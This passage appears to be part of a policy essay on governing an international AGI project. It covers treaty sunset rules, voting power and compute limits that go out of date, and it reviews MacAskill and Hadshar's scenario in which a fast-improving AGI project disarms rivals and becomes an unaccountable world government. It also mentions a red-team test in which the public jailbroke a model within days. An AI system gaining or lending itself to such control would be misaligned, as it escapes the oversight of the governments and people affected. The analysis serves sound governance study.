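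The members' incentive to compromise depends on what happens if they cannot agree by the deadline. If the ban lapses, any great power that wants to race can block the renewal. If the old terms continue, the members who benefit from them can block any change. A third option is to continue the ban but also require the joint project to stop training larger models. Then nobody could gain a technological lead by stalling, and the states most eager for AGI would have the strongest reason to compromise. This seems the best of the partial answers, although it works only if the members can make a powerful project stop.

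Members could also agree beforehand on what would count as success. None of the arms-control and environmental treaties that Finke surveys lists conditions under which its purpose has been achieved and the whole treaty ends, and such conditions are hard to write for AI. Finke describes a safety test in which people spent a combined 3,000 hours trying to make a model give harmful answers, and nobody succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developer opened the test to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days, so a treaty that had accepted the first result would have lifted its limit too early.

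Finke considers making a joint AGI project a condition for relaxing the limit. But if the condition required a particular country to take part, that country could keep the limit in force for everyone by staying out.

### When the project outgrows its members

Voting rules assume that a project's leaders will still need its members after a vote. *Thoughts on AGI and world government* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2026) explains how that could stop being true. Whoever builds the first AGI must decide what rules it will follow. The obvious choice is to give the project's board final authority, including over changes to those rules, and the board would then control the AGI and the systems it went on to build. If AI improved itself very quickly, the project might soon be able to automate nearly the whole economy, raise an army, disarm other powers without bloodshed and stop anyone else from building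 superintelligence. It would then be a de facto world government, and although it could choose to give power back, nobody could force it to.

The argument depends on how fast AI improves, how long the improvement lasts and how much of it the project can achieve without outside help. If chips, factories or experiments limit the project's progress, rivals catch up and members keep their leverage. MacAskill and Hadshar say only that nobody can rule out the dangerous case, and they ask what kind of project would be best if it happened.

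They propose a project run by several governments, because a company's rules were never meant to govern political power. They support this with a simple model, which assumes that the leader of a democracy has a 20 percent chance at any time of wanting to rule as an autocrat. If seizing the project takes n leaders acting together, the chance that all of them want to is 0.2^n, which is 0.16 percent for four leaders. Over five successive leaders, a project that one person could seize has a 67 percent chance of meeting at least one would-be autocrat. If seizing it takes four leaders, the chance that all four want to in at least one of five such periods is under 1 percent.

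The model treats leaders as independent, but democracies often elect similar leaders at about the same time. The relevant n is also the number of leaders needed to take physical control, which a voting rule does not set. Even if a treaty requires six founders to approve a decision, a single government can send soldiers into the data centres. In MacAskill's plan, the kill switches and the divided key are meant to raise n, which could otherwise be one.

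The members of a larger coalition can restrain the project from within, but they also make it harder for outsiders to stop. MacAskill and Hadshar point out that other countries could threaten war, or withhold parts for chip-making, to get a share of a leading country's AGI. These threats would be less likely to succeed against a consortium that had more military power, controlled the whole chip supply chain and faced fewer adversaries.

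Two readers questioned whether democratic governments are reliable enough for this argument to hold. One observed that voters often agree more with like-minded foreigners than with their compatriots. The same political movement could therefore win in several member countries, and checks that looked separate would fail at the same time. The other noted that elected officials have never had the chance to seize so much power so quickly, and proposed training AI across many small computers with many owners. Training this way would be slow with present methods, but the worry about officials seizing power is reasonable.

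A vote could have more lasting force if members used it, before the project became too strong, to set rules that the AI must follow even against the board, such as refusing any order to disarm a member state. The draft treaty for Intelsat for AGI goes partway by suggesting that the AI should not be loyal to any single country or person. If developers could train an AI to keep such rules reliably, it would enforce the members' agreement after they could no longer enforce it themselves. Members would have to check that nobody had secretly trained it to obey someone else, and to get the rules right, because they might not be able to correct them.

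MacAskill and Hadshar would restrict the governing coalition to democracies. In a survey of 24 countries, 64 percent of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern their country, compared with 31 percent in the countries most likely to join. They also argue that going from one ruler to a hundred million represented people is a gain of eight orders of magnitude, while going from hundreds of millions to all eight billion adds only about one. Counting in orders of magnitude makes sense as a measure of how many different moral views the decision-makers might hold, but it is a poor measure of fairness because it treats the exclusion of most of humanity as a small loss.

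MacAskill and Hadshar's case against giving every country one vote is stronger, because about a hundred small countries would each have at least a hundred times as much voting power per person as the United States. They would instead give outsiders benefits and guarantees of sovereignty, partly to reduce the risk that frightened governments steal model weights or attack data centres. But outsiders would have to trust those guarantees when the coalition no longer needed their goodwill.

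### One project or several

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) tentatively concludes that merging the AGI developers of the United States and its allies would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. Rival companies have the expertise to notice misconduct in each other's systems and a reason to expose it. They also have to sell their best models to survive, which puts advanced AI in many hands. A single project could adopt rules to the same effect, but its leaders could later drop them without losing customers to a competitor. Forethought had seen no plan that explained what would stop a central project from ignoring its checks once it was powerful enough.

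Supporters argue that a merger would reduce racing among Western companies and improve security. Forethought thinks governments could get much of both by regulating several companies. A merger might also alarm China into speeding up, and one very large project could attract more determined spies and have more staff and buildings to protect. But the 2024 note assumes that regulation would work fairly well. One commenter objected that every extra project is another chance for someone to build a misaligned system. In most of the AI race models discussed under Bostrom's proposal, more competitors add danger unless a common rule binds them all.

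In January 2026 Forethought published MacAskill's tentative case for an international project. His position is compatible with the earlier note, which compares one Western project with several. A single Western project would probably answer to the American government, whereas MacAskill wants other governments to have real control. He also gives particular weight to the possibility that some project will end up governing the world. If the partners' vetoes failed, his project would closely resemble the merger that the earlier note warns against.

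Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum blockchain, doubts that people would trust any one body with a monopoly. In his essay *My techno-optimism* (2023), he reported nine small polls on Twitter. In every one, most respondents preferred delaying highly advanced AI by a decade to letting a single group monopolise it, whether a company, a government or a multinational body. Buterin's followers don't represent the general public, and respondents had nothing at stake in their answers. Still, the results are a problem for supporters of MAGIC, who are counting on an international body to seem more trustworthy than a company.

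Those who favour a government project can reply that private competition may also end with one winner. According to MacAskill and Hadshar, a company's AGI would by default obey either its chief executive or its board and largest shareholders, and a chief executive with AGI might outwit the board. They expect the government to step in before that happens, which would produce a government project anyway, but a hasty one without foreign partners. His experience of trying to keep Ethereum decentralised made Buterin worry that a balance among many powerful AIs would be unstable.

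The 2024 note argues that a single winner is not inevitable. Rising costs should reduce the number of developers, but if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two companies could split the revenue and both make a profit. This assumes that they do not compete on price, because a price war would shrink the revenue. The richer company might start one deliberately.

Forethought also suggests rules to stop the leading developer from getting too far ahead of its rivals. The leader might have to offer cheap access to models almost as good as its best, or sell other developers the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best. Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as more operations. If the largest runs grow by a factor of 4.5 a year and algorithms become three times more efficient, a tenfold difference is a lead of about eleven months. If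 efficiency rose by a factor of 100,000 in a year, the case MacAskill considers, the lead would be ten weeks. The permitted lead would therefore shrink as progress sped up, without any new negotiation. But selling weights would also put powerful models in more places where thieves could copy them, and a government would still have to enforce the rule against the strongest company in the world.

Forethought mentions a design between one project and several, in which a central body does only the basic training and safety testing, and private companies adapt its models and sell them. The central body could not charge customers what it liked or decide how they used AI, and no Western rival would be racing it to train larger models. Its staff would still have the newest model before anyone else, so the design limits the body's commercial power more than its ability to stage a coup. Alternatively,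 several companies could train models but need a central body's approval for any large increase in capability, an arrangement close to an inspectorate.

### How quickly the numbers go out of date

In October 2023 Hausenloy and colleagues suggested banning training runs above 10^24 FLOP outside MAGIC. In January 2026 the draft treaty in Forethought's note set its limit at 10^27, a thousand times higher.

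Part of that increase reflects industry-wide growth in training compute. GPT-4 took an estimated 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and growth by a factor of 4.5 a year from March 2023 gives about 1.5 × 10^27 by January 2026, or 75 times as much. The remaining factor of about 13 comes from a difference in aims. MAGIC's limit was a twentieth of the compute used for the best existing model, because it was meant to stop work already under way. MacAskill's limit was about two-thirds of what the trend predicts for the largest runs, so it would have restricted almost no one.

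A fixed limit restricts frontier developers more over time, even as it allows more capable models. By December 2026 the same trend reaches about 5.5 × 10^27 FLOP, so a limit of 10^27 would be less than a fifth of the compute used in the largest run. More companies would want to exceed the limit, and they would press the treaty's members to raise it. Meanwhile, a run just under the limit would produce a better model every year as algorithms improved. Barnett's range implies that algorithms became about 12 to 10,000 times more efficient between the two proposals. Measured by what a run can achieve, the 2026 limit is therefore at least 12,000 times as permissive as the 2023 limit.

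MAGIC's designers expected to lower their limit, while MacAskill's draft allows the project to raise or lower the limit. The limit must fall if any model above a certain capability could cause a disaster, but it could rise as the project advances if the main danger is that someone will overtake the project.

A limit on training also misses some newer sources of progress. Developers now get much better results by refining a model after its main training run and by letting it compute for longer on each question. Computing for longer on a question uses no training compute. Even a strict limit would therefore slow progress without stopping it.

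Treaty drafters could make the limit fall automatically, for example to a third of its value each year, unless members voted otherwise. After five years the limit would be 243 times lower, but if algorithms improved tenfold each year, outsiders at the limit could still have about 410 times as much effective compute as at the start. A schedule is better than a fixed number because delay would no longer favour whoever wanted a loose limit, but someone independent of the project would have to keep checking the schedule. The problem is worse for bans that last decades. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) discusses risks that might justify slowing or stopping AI progress for that long. Its plan to build up the agreement in stages would at least give governments chances to revise the terms.

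Finke mentions that a limit could instead apply to what an AI is able to do, such as copy itself without help or carry out cyberattacks at a given level. Better algorithms would not make such limits obsolete. But nobody has yet defined these abilities precisely enough to stop developers who want to get round the definition. Finke therefore finds it more promising to combine a limit that is easier to verify, such as one on compute, with agreed conditions for relaxing it.

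Political numbers can instead last too long. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, only states that tested a bomb before 1967 still count as nuclear-weapon states, although other countries have since built their own. An American share of 52 percent, or a list of founders based on who made chip equipment in 2026, could likewise outlast the conditions that justified it. Members with a favourable share would have a strong reason to keep it, whereas companies would demand a new compute limit within a year or two.
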